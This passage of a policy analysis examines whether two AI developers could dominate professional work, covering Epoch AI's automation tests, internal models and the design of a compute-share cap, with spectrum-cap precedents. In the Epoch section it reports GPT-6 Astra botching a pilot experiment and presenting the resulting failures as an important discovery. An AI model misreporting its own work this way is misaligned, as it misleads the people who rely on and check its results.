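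Nadella's critics have focused on Microsoft's interest in his advice. Javaid Sofi, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, describes the advice as an old strategy of making whatever customers buy alongside your product cheap. Microsoft did this in the 1980s by licensing its operating system to every maker of personal computers, which made the machines interchangeable and left most of the profit in software. If companies can swap one model for another, model developers lose pricing power, but companies can still keep their data and the tools around the model in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Azure took in more than $75 billion in the 2025 financial year, while one estimate puts revenue from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, at $2–4 billion.

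Microsoft also has something to lose if models become cheap commodities. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, it owned about 27 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $135 billion. Nadella's views have also changed. In March 2025 he said models were already becoming commodities, but The Decoder reads the 2026 essay as a sign that this is happening more slowly than he had hoped.

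Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, made a similar complaint in July and said business customers were privately "livid" with their AI suppliers. Palantir sells software that lets a company use any model while keeping its data to itself, so his warning also helps Palantir's business. Nolan points out both conflicts of interest. Her report contains no case of a developer breaking its promise to a business customer.

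Sofi still thinks the advice is worth taking, but argues that it replaces one dependence with another. A company that builds its learning loop from one cloud provider's tools may have to rebuild much of it and retrain its staff to leave that provider. The comparison with outsourcing is also a problem for Nadella. Sofi cites a study of the iPhone 7 which found that Chinese labour received about 1 per cent of the price and Apple 42 per cent. He concludes that profit went to the company that controlled the product and the customer relationship. In AI, that company could be a model developer, a cloud company or a law firm with loyal clients.

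### When compute becomes labour

At the end of their August conversation, Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if AI systems could do whole jobs. He imagined OpenAI with the equivalent of 10 million workers in 2026, 100 million in 2027 and a billion in 2028. By the end of the decade, one company could have more AI workers than there are people on Earth. He finds it strange that people worry about governments concentrating power but pay little attention to two companies acquiring most of the world's capacity for work.

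He and Dylan Patel thought that economies of scale in training, the shortage of chips and learning from use would all increase concentration. Patel could not think of anything likely to prevent it except slower AI progress or heavy regulation.

But the number of AI workers is a poor guide to how much money or power they would bring. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a gigawatt might support a million AI office workers, who would produce $100 billion of work a year at $100,000 each. At the same wage, a billion AI workers would earn $100 trillion a year, which is close to the annual output of the world economy and more than anyone could pay. As Dylan Patel said of programmers, a large new supply would push the wage down. If it fell to $1,000 a year, the billion workers would bring in $1 trillion, and competition between developers could push the wage lower still.

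A company that rents out AI workers, such as Anthropic, is also closer to a staffing agency than to an employer. A law firm that uses Claude decides what the model works on, and keeps the result and the client. Two agencies with most of the available workers would still have a great deal of power, since they could raise their rates, turn clients away or forbid certain kinds of work, but they would not own what the workers produced.

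AI companies would become more like employers if they assigned their AI workers to the companies' own projects. Dylan Patel's example is Jane Street, a trading firm that he says earns far more from AI models than it pays for them. Suppose Jane Street made $200 million a year from a megawatt of compute and paid Anthropic $100 million for it. If Anthropic could make more than $100 million by using that megawatt itself, it would have no financial reason to sell it. Dylan Patel had earlier been reassured that users keep most of the value, but Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the Jane Street argument undermines that reassurance.

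So far, the internal work that competes with customers for chips is mostly AI research. Moving chips from customers to research makes AI work scarcer and more expensive for everyone else, but it doesn't move Anthropic into the business of law or accounting. To become a large employer in those professions, a developer would need models that can finish the work without a professional checking it.

Epoch AI has tested how close AI models are to doing its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes five kinds of task that the research group does regularly, including designing graphics and planning research projects. Models had to gather the background, use the tools and produce the finished work. Staff then graded it by the standards they apply to a human colleague. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.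 In the October round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models did as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a firm can't safely rely on one of them to check another's work.

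The mistakes are why a score of 65 per cent doesn't amount to 65 per cent of a job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. Someone has to find such errors before a client does, which takes much of the skill needed to do the work properly. The models did better on well-defined jobs, such as programming and data analysis, than on those that called for judgement.

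The test may make AI look further from replacing staff than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that AI can do biases the results towards failure. The best score also rose by 17 points in the three weeks or so between the two rounds. However, Epoch is a small research group that studies AI, and its work may be unlike that of an insurer or a firm of architects.

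Results for freelance work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often AI completes real paid projects at least as well as a professional did, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test began. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, about twice the 8.3 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

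Models that can't do a whole job can still take work away from people. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an August 2026 survey in which one in five American workers said AI now does tasks they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Junior staff and outside suppliers may therefore be the most affected at first, while the firm that hired them keeps the client.

### Keeping the best models inside the company

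A developer could also gain an advantage by using a model that nobody else can buy. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argued that the gap between internal and public models will probably widen. His main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.

Releasing a model takes work that doesn't advance this research. The company has to build safeguards against misuse, prepare the product for its cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model for tasks like making presentations. As research speeds up, the company gives up more progress for each week it spends on this work. Releasing a model that threatens office jobs could also provoke the public or the government, while the same model used only inside the company attracts little notice. And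 the company may see little to gain from selling today's model compared with being first to reach a much better one.

The same delay would also matter more if AI began improving itself. Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the August conversation that self-improving AI could bring three to six years' worth of progress in one year. At that rate, a model held back for six months would be one and a half to three years ahead of what customers could buy, measured by today's pace. A consultancy would struggle to compete for clients with a developer that had such a model.

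Patel's proposed remedy builds on a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a better one. Patel would require developers to keep the model on public sale throughout the wait, which would last at least 90 days. Companies could still delay a release to make a model safe, but they could not use it to develop its successor in the meantime. He thinks a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for developing its successor.

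The rule would address knowledge work only indirectly. It would restrict the use of an unreleased model to build its successor, but the developer could still use that model to trade shares or write consulting reports. To prevent this, a government would need a different rule, perhaps one requiring a developer to offer outside firms any model it uses to sell its own services.

Developers have strong reasons to keep selling access to their best models, even if secrecy is attractive. Anthropic owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and needs revenue every quarter to pay them. If it held back its best model, OpenAI or Google could release a comparable one and take its customers. This competitive pressure weakens if one company gets so far ahead that nobody else has a comparable model, which is the situation Patel fears.

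Most office work may not need the best model. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most powerful public model, is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, though it is well worth using for long or difficult tasks. Fable costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 5.5. A job with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output would cost $16 with Fable and $8 with Opus. The extra $8 is trivial for a merger agreement, but a company that ran the job 10,000 times a day would pay an extra $80,000 a day. Kan and colleagues also say that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They expect frontier models to matter most in fields such as law, finance, quantitative trading, biology and software engineering.

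A trading firm can lose from unequal access to AI models even if the models' developers never trade. On a podcast sponsored by Jane Street, Dylan Patel said that the firm has an exclusive contract with OpenAI for an especially fast version of GPT-5.6. Competitors may be able to buy the same model and still lose money to Jane Street because its version responds faster.

### What a model does not supply

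A client who hires a law firm or an auditor pays for text and also for a firm that knows the client's history, holds a licence, keeps confidential records and accepts responsibility for mistakes. A model company can add some of these advantages, but usually by hiring people or buying a firm, which is slower than releasing software.

Licences are the strongest barrier. Most American states bar non-lawyers from owning law firms, so Anthropic could not simply open one. Arizona dropped the restriction in 2021, and England has allowed outside owners for longer, so legislators can remove this protection if they think clients would benefit. Liability is another barrier. An auditor who signs a company's accounts can be sued over them, while model companies' standard terms cap what they owe for a wrong answer. A developer that wanted to earn audit fees would have to accept the auditor's liability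 and, judging by Epoch AI's test, would have to pay for quite a few mistakes.

Private data and trust protect some firms more than others. A hospital's records or a bank's transaction history can make an ordinary model more useful than a better model that lacks them. A consultancy that mostly summarises public information has no such advantage, though a board that wants outside support for a decision may still trust its name.

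Customers can also spread their work among suppliers. Most large companies already use or are testing several, and open-weight models give them a cheaper option for many routine tasks. Nolan adds that some companies began to consider a second supplier after the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models. But Sofi notes that models behave differently and use different formats, so a company that switches may have to test and rebuild part of its system. A firm that has kept its own tests can do this in weeks, but one that has let a single supplier's agent run its accounts for two years may not know what it would need to rebuild.

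In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) go further and argue that model companies will not keep the largest profits. They expect each new model to become a commodity within months, and lasting wealth to go to whoever holds the scarce positions that AI has to pass through before it is useful. They call these positions commanding heights, a phrase Lenin used in 1922 for the industries the Soviet state kept under its control. Their historical examples are Gutenberg, who went insolvent, and the American railways, where the greatest fortunes went to people who had never built a locomotive.

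They also expect licensing to protect professionals in rich countries, but much of the outsourced office work in cities such as Bangalore to disappear. They expect future firms to have a few highly paid people directing work that models mostly do, so a law firm could prosper while employing far fewer lawyers.

The argument has two weaknesses. The premium on new capabilities could last as long as OpenAI and Anthropic keep improving their models, even though old capabilities quickly become cheap. A model company could also take one of these positions itself, by buying the application that a profession already uses or by becoming the assistant through which employees do all their work. Manidis and Roberts warn that such positions don't last for ever, citing Warren Buffett, who bought newspapers until 2012 and sold them all in 2020 for less than half of what he had paid.

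### Which work is most exposed

Work that is easy to automate is not necessarily exposed to a duopoly. If a dozen models can sort invoices, their developers have to compete on price, and most of the saving goes to customers. A duopoly gains power over a profession only if AI does much of the valuable work, weaker models are not good enough, and the leading developers can reach customers without going through a licensed or trusted firm. The ratings in the last column are judgements based on this evidence, since nobody has measured exposure directly.

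| Kind of work | What AI can do now | Need for a leading model | Developers' route to the customer | Exposure to the two leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Most well-defined tasks | High for long or difficult projects | Direct, through their own coding tools | Highest |
| Research, analysis and consulting reports | Good drafts that need expert review | Fairly high | Direct for small clients, harder for large ones | Medium and rising |
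| Trading and investment | Analysis and software | High, because small advantages pay well | Sales to firms, or trading for themselves | Medium, mainly through unequal access |
| Routine office work | Many repetitive tasks | Low | Direct, but with many competing suppliers | Low, despite heavy automation |
| Legal, medical and audit work that a professional must sign | Research, drafting and checking | High for difficult cases | Usually through a licensed professional | Lowest |

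Programming stands out because a computer can test much of the output, programmers need no licence, and the leading model companies already sell to them directly. It is also the only field with documented conflict between a model developer and the applications that depend on it. Even so, Cursor's users can choose among several models, and a software company with its own customers and data has more to sell than code. Companies whose main product is convenient access to someone else's model are most at risk.

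Consulting and research could become much more exposed if the gains in Epoch AI's test continue. Few jobs in these fields require a licence, and a client who can get a sound market study from a model for $16 may stop paying a junior analyst to write one. Senior consultants would probably keep the work that depends on judgement and knowing the client, but that work is a small part of what large consultancies bill for.

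In law and auditing, licensing rules reserve the final sign-off for licensed professionals, but not the research and drafting that come before it. A law firm could therefore keep all its clients and still become dependent on its AI supplier. If it replaces most of its junior lawyers with one model, it will have little bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

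## Designing a cap on share of compute

A compute cap is meant to make customers such as law firms and software companies less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic by guaranteeing that other developers have enough chips to offer a good alternative. An investor, several researchers and the sponsors of a California bill have proposed related limits. But nobody appears to have published a detailed cap, with a percentage, a definition of what counts and a rule for the excess, so a drafter would have to design most of it from scratch.

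### Who has proposed a limit

The most specific suggestion comes from Greg Jensen, who oversees investment strategy at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Bridgewater's page on him, *Greg Jensen*, lists a conversation with The Information, dated 17 September 2026, about why the largest holders of AI compute "should be regulated like systemically important banks", meaning banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system.

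According to 华尔街见闻, Jensen would put any company with more than a certain share of US or global AI compute, for example 5 per cent, under closer oversight. A company could pass this threshold and keep growing. Separately, he said that a ceiling on how much compute one company may hold would not be unacceptable. He compared it to position limits, which restrict how many contracts one trader may hold in some financial markets. He named no level for the ceiling, so he has not proposed a 5 per cent cap.

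OpenAI used about 11 per cent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. A 5 per cent threshold would have placed it under supervision, while a 5 per cent cap would have forced it to give up more than half its chips. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory also had more than 5 per cent of the world total. SpaceXAI had about 4 per cent, but it might have exceeded a 5 per cent limit based on American compute alone. Dylan Patel says that about 70 per cent of new AI capacity is in the United States. If the same was true of the existing stock, SpaceXAI's compute came to about 5.5 per cent of the American total.

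HedgeCo's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) reports that Bridgewater has discussed its ideas informally with policymakers from both parties. Bridgewater also wants regulators to interview AI companies' staff regularly about the risks of new models. The firm invests in the industry and could gain if the public accepted AI more readily, though it says it would be subject to the rules it recommends. Jensen and Bridgewater variously refer to companies that own, hold or control compute, so it is unclear whether a company that rents compute, such as Anthropic, would count.

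Dylan Patel did not propose a cap when he made his forecast. In the same conversation, Dwarkesh Patel said people needed to work out what a decentralised future would look like if AI still had large economies of scale. He saw government control as the alternative. Dylan Patel replied that he trusted neither the government nor the heads of the two companies.

Other proposals limit the amount of compute a company can use, rather than its share. Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* (2023) mentions that Connor Leahy, head of the AI start-up Conjecture, had recommended such a cap for AI companies. Leahy's concern was safety. A fixed limit would restrain every large developer, even in a market with fifty equal competitors.

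*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a developer's own compute that goes to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", rapid improvement driven by AI doing AI research, by about a year. In their example, a slightly looser limit raises the share of compute that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. If OpenAI and Anthropic shifted their compute in this way, they could sell far more without renting more chips, so such a rule might make the market for models more concentrated in the short run.

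Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced. The bill would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving developers could devote to AI that improves itself, but not their total compute. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter.

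### How the limit depends on rivals

Let x be one operator's compute and R the compute of everyone else. The operator's share is x/(x + R), so a cap of c requires

x/(x + R) ≤ c.

Multiplying both sides by x + R and collecting the terms in x gives x(1 − c) ≤ cR, or

x ≤ cR/(1 − c).

A cap of 25 per cent lets a company hold up to a third as much compute as all its rivals combined, while a cap of 5 per cent lets it hold up to one nineteenth as much. A company already at the cap can add one chip only when its rivals together add three under the 25 per cent cap, or nineteen under the 5 per cent cap.

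A company can therefore break the rule without buying anything. Suppose it has 10 gigawatts, its rivals have 30 and the cap is 25 per cent. If a rival with 6 gigawatts goes bankrupt and its data centres close, the limit falls to 8 gigawatts and the company has to give up 2. This would happen most often in a downturn, when buyers for the surplus would be hardest to find. A drafter could avoid this by suspending the duty to shrink whenever total compute falls.

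The company also benefits when other operators buy chips, especially operators that don't compete with it. A government's weather-forecasting cluster would raise the limit as much as a cluster of the same size built by a new rival to ChatGPT. Thousands of old processors that nobody wants to run would also raise it, unless the regulator excluded them from the total.

When two companies are both at a 25 per cent cap, everyone else must have the other half of the compute, so each of the two may hold half as much as all other operators combined. On Patel's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic would have about 62 per cent of the world's computing output at the end of 2028. If they had equal shares, each would have to come down from 31 to 25 per cent, and other operators would have to take over 12 per cent of the world's compute. If nobody else could afford it, each leader could use only half of the others'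 38 per cent, or 19 per cent of the original total, and almost a quarter of the world's compute would stand idle.

A 5 per cent cap requires at least 20 operators, and with exactly 20, each would have to be at the limit. The market for leading models is unlikely to support that many developers, so the cap would leave much of the world's compute with companies that do something else, such as running open-weight models or ranking advertisements.

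### Owner or operator

Capping owners makes sense if the main worry is the power of the hyperscalers. In *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) criticises the head of Meta for promising to spread AI widely while discussing only models and applications. Goodman argues that control of compute is as powerful a tool of domination as secret model weights. A 25 per cent cap on owners would stop Google from increasing its share.

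An owner can avoid such a cap by moving its chips to another legal entity. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says these companies already fund and carry out data-centre deals through special-purpose vehicles. These are separate companies set up for a single project, and their debts do not appear on the parent's balance sheet. The institute objects that they hide a company's financial health from investors, but they could also hide its share of compute. A rule would have to count machines toward the share of whoever bears the risk and has the right to use them, regardless of who legally owns them.

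OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so the law would need an operator cap to restrain them. The easiest way to avoid such a cap is to buy a service instead of renting chips. Anthropic could let Amazon run Claude on chips that Amazon controls and take a share of the sales. Amazon's Bedrock already works much like this. A statute could count such chips toward the share of the company that earns most of the money from them. But OpenAI booked only a fifth of the revenue when Microsoft sold its models, so those chips would not have counted toward OpenAI's share. Other developers could avoid the rule by writing contracts that gave them just under half the revenue.

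The law could instead count each chip against both its owner and its operator. This would close the gap but make the rule much stricter. A 25 per cent cap would then require at least four large owners as well as four operators, and Google would reach its limit partly because of chips that Anthropic directs.

### Affiliates and long leases

Any cap needs a rule for when to count companies with close ties as one, or a company at the limit could set up a second company. Investments and supply contracts between AI companies make such a rule hard to write. Fideres, an economic consultancy, reports that Amazon has agreed to invest up to $33 billion in Anthropic, alongside a commitment of more than $100 billion of Amazon cloud capacity over a decade. Amazon has a cloud agreement of similar size with OpenAI. If a large supply contract made two companies affiliates, Amazon would be affiliated with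 both developers, and the law would treat the two leading rivals as one business.

A fixed ownership threshold is clearer than a broader test of control but easier to avoid. If the law counted companies as one when they were linked by a stake of 25 per cent or more, Microsoft, which held about 27 per cent of OpenAI in late 2025, could sell enough shares to fall below the threshold and keep its commercial agreements. A better test would also consider board seats, vetoes and exclusive rights to capacity, though it would take longer to apply and give companies more to dispute in court.

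The cap has to specify when leased compute starts to count, because operators often sign leases long before the chips are running. If only working chips count, a company can reserve much of the next three years' supply and stay under the cap until the data centers open, by which time its rivals may find no capacity left to lease. If leases count from signing, the regulator also needs to know every other company's future deliveries, because an operator's limit depends on them.

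A regulator could apply the cap to working chips but require approval for any contract that would probably put the operator over the limit once the chips are delivered. Companies might respond by replacing long leases with options, or with short leases that renew automatically. The approval rule would therefore have to cover any right to future capacity, whatever the contract calls it.

### Stock or additions

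A cap on stock limits a company's share of all existing compute, while a cap on additions limits its share of each year's new supply. A cap on additions doesn't require anyone to give up chips, but it works slowly. Suppose a company has 40 of the world's 100 gigawatts, the total grows by half each year, and the cap lets the company take a quarter of the growth. Its share falls to 35 per cent after one year and 29 per cent after three.

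An additions cap can also penalise a company that is still small. A newcomer with 2 per cent of the stock might buy 30 per cent of one year's new chips and still end the year with only 11 per cent of the total. The cap would block that purchase unless it applied only to companies that were already large.

The US Commerce Department has drafted rules that could serve as a model for policing additions to a company's compute. According to Capacity, a trade publication, companies anywhere in the world would need American approval before buying AI chips from makers such as Nvidia and AMD, and the process would depend on the size of the order. The rules are meant to give the US government control over the supply of chips, and it may yet drop them. But an official reviewing a large order could also check the buyer's share of compute. Buyers could evade the size tiers by splitting an order among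 several subsidiaries.

An additions cap also misses chips that change hands after their first sale. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, for example, added no chips to the world's supply. To cover such a lease, the law would have to count it as an addition for the new operator. A stock cap covers it automatically, but if the regulator measured stock on only one day a year, an operator could lend out its surplus around that day and take it back afterwards. Measuring average stock over each quarter would make such lending much less useful.

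### A national or global total

A cap on share of US compute would be easier to enforce than a global one, because American regulators can inspect data centres in the United States and demand records from companies that do business there. But it would also encourage companies to build elsewhere, since a data centre in Canada or the Gulf can serve American customers and run research for a developer in San Francisco.

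A global cap removes that incentive, but it makes American companies' limits depend on compute that American regulators can't inspect and that American customers, including start-ups, may be unable to rent. Chinese chips would count towards the rivals' total. Patel thinks China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, mostly of domestic chips that would do the work of only about 20 gigawatts of American ones. Under a 25 per cent cap, this would raise an American company's limit by almost 17 gigawatts if the cap were based on power, or by about 7 if it were adjusted for chip quality.

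Jensen's phrase "US or global" suggests applying both tests, so that a company would be covered if it exceeded either share. The US test would protect customers and start-ups in the United States, while the global test would cover a company that moved its new capacity abroad. The cap could instead apply to a company's share of the combined compute of the United States and allied countries that share their data, which would cover most of the places where American developers are likely to build.

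### Training or all use

A cap on training alone would target the race to build better models and let companies serve as many customers as they liked, but a developer at its limit could describe the answer-generating stage of training as inference. The same chips do both, and the computation is often identical. Much of reinforcement learning consists of producing answers, just as a model does for customers. Patel expects most compute to go to this kind of work, with a falling share left for paying customers.

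Larsen and Dean try to prevent such relabelling with detailed records. Every job on a company's chips would have an entry listing its purpose, the user, the type of chip, the hours it ran, the model and the data. Their categories separate research from customer traffic, internal use and safety monitoring, and their disclosures also show how much of the customer traffic the developer later trained on. They concede that basic records would not stop a company determined to cheat, and propose further measures to strengthen the audits.

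In its comments on a draft California policy report, the Institute for Law & AI warns that thresholds based on training compute can become obsolete as methods improve, as developers distil one model into another and as models do more computing at the time of use. The amount of compute allowed under a share cap would at least rise with the total supply of chips. But if the cap applied only to training, a company could still gain an advantage by having a finished model use far more compute on each answer than competitors could afford.

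Counting all use of compute is simpler and harder to evade. But the cap would then cover the chips that Google and Meta use for search results and advertisements, and those companies would ask for an exemption. If they got one, they could claim that chips were ranking advertisements and move them to Gemini or another model overnight. The drafter would still need the detailed job records to prevent this.

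### How to compare chips

Whether a cap has any effect can depend on how compute is measured. On Patel's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have 45 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2028 measured by electrical power, but 62 per cent measured by output in calculations per second. If they had equal shares, each would have 22.5 per cent by power and 31 per cent by output, so a 25 per cent cap would bind them only if it applied to output.

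Companies would adapt to whichever unit the law used. If it counted chips, they would buy fewer, larger ones. If it counted power, they would keep the newest hardware and leave older machines to others. Rated calculations per second would be a better unit, but it can understate the capacity of chips built for inference, where speed often depends on how quickly a processor can read a model's parameters from memory. An operator could buy chips with modest ratings but plenty of fast memory, and serve more customers than its official share implied.

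Larsen and Dean's system applies a weight to each type of chip, so an hour on Amazon's Trainium2 counts differently from an hour on Nvidia's GB200. For a share cap, the regulator could time each type on a fixed set of training and inference tasks and base its weight on the better of the two results. The weights would have to be public before companies placed their orders, and changes would have to apply equally to every owner of the chip. Otherwise a revision to the weights could suddenly put a company over the limit.

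### What to do with the excess

The mildest rule bars a company above the cap from adding compute until its share falls to the cap, which can happen quickly when world supply is growing fast. Under a 25 per cent cap, a company with 35 per cent would comply once the world total had grown by 40 per cent. Patel's figures imply growth from about 80 to 130 gigawatts in 2027, so the company would reach the cap in roughly eight months. But other operators would have to buy all the new chips. If they could not, manufacturers would probably cut production and the company's share would fall more slowly.

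If the law measured power or the number of chips, a company under such a freeze could still raise its output by replacing old chips with new ones. Measuring output would prevent this. The company might also pay a supplier to build new capacity and hold it for the company's later use, so the freeze would have to cover options and future leases.

Requiring the company to rent out its excess compute takes effect sooner, but it is easy to abuse. The company could rent chips to a friendly firm that used them only to serve the company's own model, or keep the right to take them back at a month's notice. The law could set a minimum lease length and forbid conditions on what the renter runs. Even then, the renter would depend on a larger competitor for its hardware.

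A forced sale ends that relationship if there is a suitable buyer. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need their own software and expertise, so fewer companies could use them well than could use Nvidia's. A seller would try to sell its oldest machines first, or to keep a right to buy back what it sold. Anthropic could not sell most of its compute because it rents the hardware. It would have to transfer its leases, which would need the owners' consent, or keep paying for chips it was no longer allowed to use. A workable statute would have to give operators a right to transfer such leases.

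### Who gets the freed compute

Suppose the largest companies have 35, 30, 15 and 10 per cent of the world's compute, and ten small firms have 1 per cent each. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is

35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + (10 × 1²) = 2,460.

A 25 per cent cap takes 10 percentage points from the largest company and 5 from the next. The table shows how the index changes depending on where those 15 points go.

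| Who takes the freed 15 points | Resulting shares (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet: before the cap | 35, 30, 15, 10, ten at 1 | 2,460 |
| Third firm takes 10, fourth takes 5 | 25, 25, 25, 15, ten at 1 | 2,110 |
| All other firms, in proportion to size | 25, 25, 21.4, 14.3, ten at 1.4 | about 1,934 |
| One new firm | 25, 25, 15, 15, 10, ten at 1 | 1,810 |
| Ten small firms, equally | 25, 25, 15, 10, ten at 2.5 | about 1,638 |

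The cap lowers the index by 350 points if the third and fourth firms buy the chips, and by a further 472 if the ten small firms get them instead. Who gets the chips therefore matters at least as much as the limit, and in this example it determines whether the index stays above the American threshold of 1,800.

An index of shares can also stay the same when total compute falls. If the two leaders switched off their excess and nobody took it over, they would have to shrink to 17.5 units each, so that together they matched the other firms' combined 35. The shares and the index would be the same as in the proportional case, but 30 per cent of the compute would be gone.

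The lowest index does not necessarily bring the most competition in leading models. At the end of 2025, 2.5 per cent of the world's working compute was about 400,000 H100 equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had used a year earlier. A firm with that much could train a good model or serve open-weight ones to many customers. It would still have a tenth of each leader's compute, and a third company with 25 per cent might put more pressure on the leaders at the frontier. A government would favour the small firms if it mainly wanted cheap, widely available models, but might prefer to strengthen the third and fourth companies if it feared a two-company race.

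An open auction would probably favour large buyers such as Google and Meta, which have the money and could use the chips immediately. Reserving part of the supply for small firms would spread it more widely, but it would also tempt the leading companies to finance start-ups that qualified on paper but ran their backers' models. The reserve would therefore need the same test for affiliates as the cap.

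Governments could also acquire computing resources and resell or lease them under their own rules, an approach that BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* describes as national "chip reserves". This could help universities and small companies that can't sign a five-year lease. But officials would then decide which developers could grow, a power that Dylan Patel would distrust in government as much as in any company.

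### Checking the numbers

A regulator has to know total compute as well as each large operator's holdings. The Washington technology think tank ITIF (2025) raised this problem when the Biden administration was planning to cap the computing power that individual countries could import. It argued that a chip seller could hardly know whether its next sale would take a country over the cap unless a government office reviewed and added up all sales, including those by foreign firms. ITIF thought this process would be highly impractical wherever the cap was set.

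The objection applies to companies too, but a share cap could be less burdensome because only a few buyers would be near the limit. The regulator could estimate total compute once a quarter and tell each large operator how many H100 equivalents it could hold until the next estimate. A seller would need to check only that a large buyer had room for its order. The limit would always be slightly out of date, but it is more important that companies can plan around it.

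Inspectors could compare chip makers' shipping records with owners' records of where chips are installed and cloud companies' records of who rents them. In 2023 the White House was considering whether to make cloud companies disclose their AI customers, Semafor reported. If a chip appears in a manufacturer's sales records but in no owner's inventory, it may be in transit, broken or hidden, and inspectors could find out which. They could also check electricity use at large sites, though it reveals little about who controls the chips inside.

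Published estimates are too rough to enforce a cap. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for OpenAI's share of world compute at the end of 2025 is about 8 to 14 per cent. Larsen and Dean believe that robust auditing could keep the error in companies' disclosures to about 6 per cent, even when companies try to cheat. If a regulator achieved the same accuracy, a company that reported 24 per cent could be slightly over a 25 per cent cap, so inspections would have to begin below the limit. A cap on all compute use would need less information than Larsen and Dean's scheme, because auditors would not have to establish what each job was for.

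A regulator could get much of the data by overseeing companies above Jensen's 5 per cent threshold. At most 19 companies can each hold more than 5 per cent of total compute, so the regulator could inspect all of them closely. Smaller operators matter mainly for calculating the total, which the regulator could estimate from chip makers' sales without inspecting every data centre.

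## What ownership caps in other industries show

No government has yet limited a company's share of compute, so the best evidence on how a cap might work comes from other industries. American and British regulators have limited how much radio spectrum one mobile operator may hold. Texas limits each company's share of generating capacity, and federal law stops large American banks from exceeding a tenth of the country's deposits through mergers. In January 2025 the US government also issued a rule limiting where companies could put their AI chips, but withdrew it four months later.

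### The American spectrum cap

Mobile operators need a licence to use radio spectrum, which is measured in megahertz (MHz). The more spectrum an operator has, the more traffic it can carry from each mast. In the early 1990s most Americans could choose between only two mobile operators. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues the licences, was preparing to auction enough spectrum for several more. In 1994 it barred any company from holding more than 45 MHz in one area. The cap applied to about 180 MHz of spectrum in each area, so at least four operators would have to share it.

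The FCC feared that a company with too much spectrum could shut out efficient rivals, or leave capacity idle to keep prices up. Supporters of a compute cap have a similar worry about chips. The existing operators had 25 MHz each, so the cap let them add at most 20 MHz in the areas they already served. The largest new licences, of 30 MHz, therefore had to go to other companies.

The FCC's *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (1999) explains how the agency counted each company's holdings towards its spectrum cap. A company normally had to count a licence if it owned at least 20 per cent of the licence holder. It also had to count the spectrum of any network it managed if it decided that network's services or prices. A compute cap could use a similar test to count rented chips towards Anthropic's share. The FCC ignored options and convertible debt until the holder turned them into shares. If a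 compute cap did the same, an investor could hold the right to take over a developer without counting any of the developer's chips towards its own total.

The telephone company BellSouth objected that the FCC's spectrum cap also covered frequencies used for data rather than phone calls. A federal appeals court sided with the FCC, which wanted to count spectrum regardless of its current use. The court thought that a spectrum cap "might actually require a bright-line rule to be effective". This supports counting AI chips toward a compute cap regardless of how they are used.

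### Entry and prices under the cap

In 1999 the FCC kept the cap, largely because the two original operators still had about 86 per cent of subscribers nationwide. It raised the limit to 55 MHz in rural areas, where few companies could afford to build networks. Two years later it voted to raise the limit to 55 MHz everywhere immediately and to abolish it on 1 January 2003 (FCC 2001).

Competition had grown quickly by then. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002) reports that 75 per cent of Americans lived in counties with at least five mobile operators at the end of 2000, although some operators served only part of a county. Mobile prices fell 12.3 per cent that year, while overall consumer prices rose 3.4 per cent. Between 1993 and 2000 the number of subscribers rose 584 per cent and the industry's revenue 384 per cent, so average revenue per subscriber fell by about 29 per cent.

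New spectrum probably explains more of this than the cap does. The auctions of the 1990s more than tripled the spectrum available for mobile phones, and no cap could have created a third operator without those auctions. The cap kept the original operators from buying much of the new spectrum, and it blocked some mergers. For example, an original operator with 25 MHz could not merge with a newcomer that had 30 MHz in the same area until the limit rose to 55 MHz.

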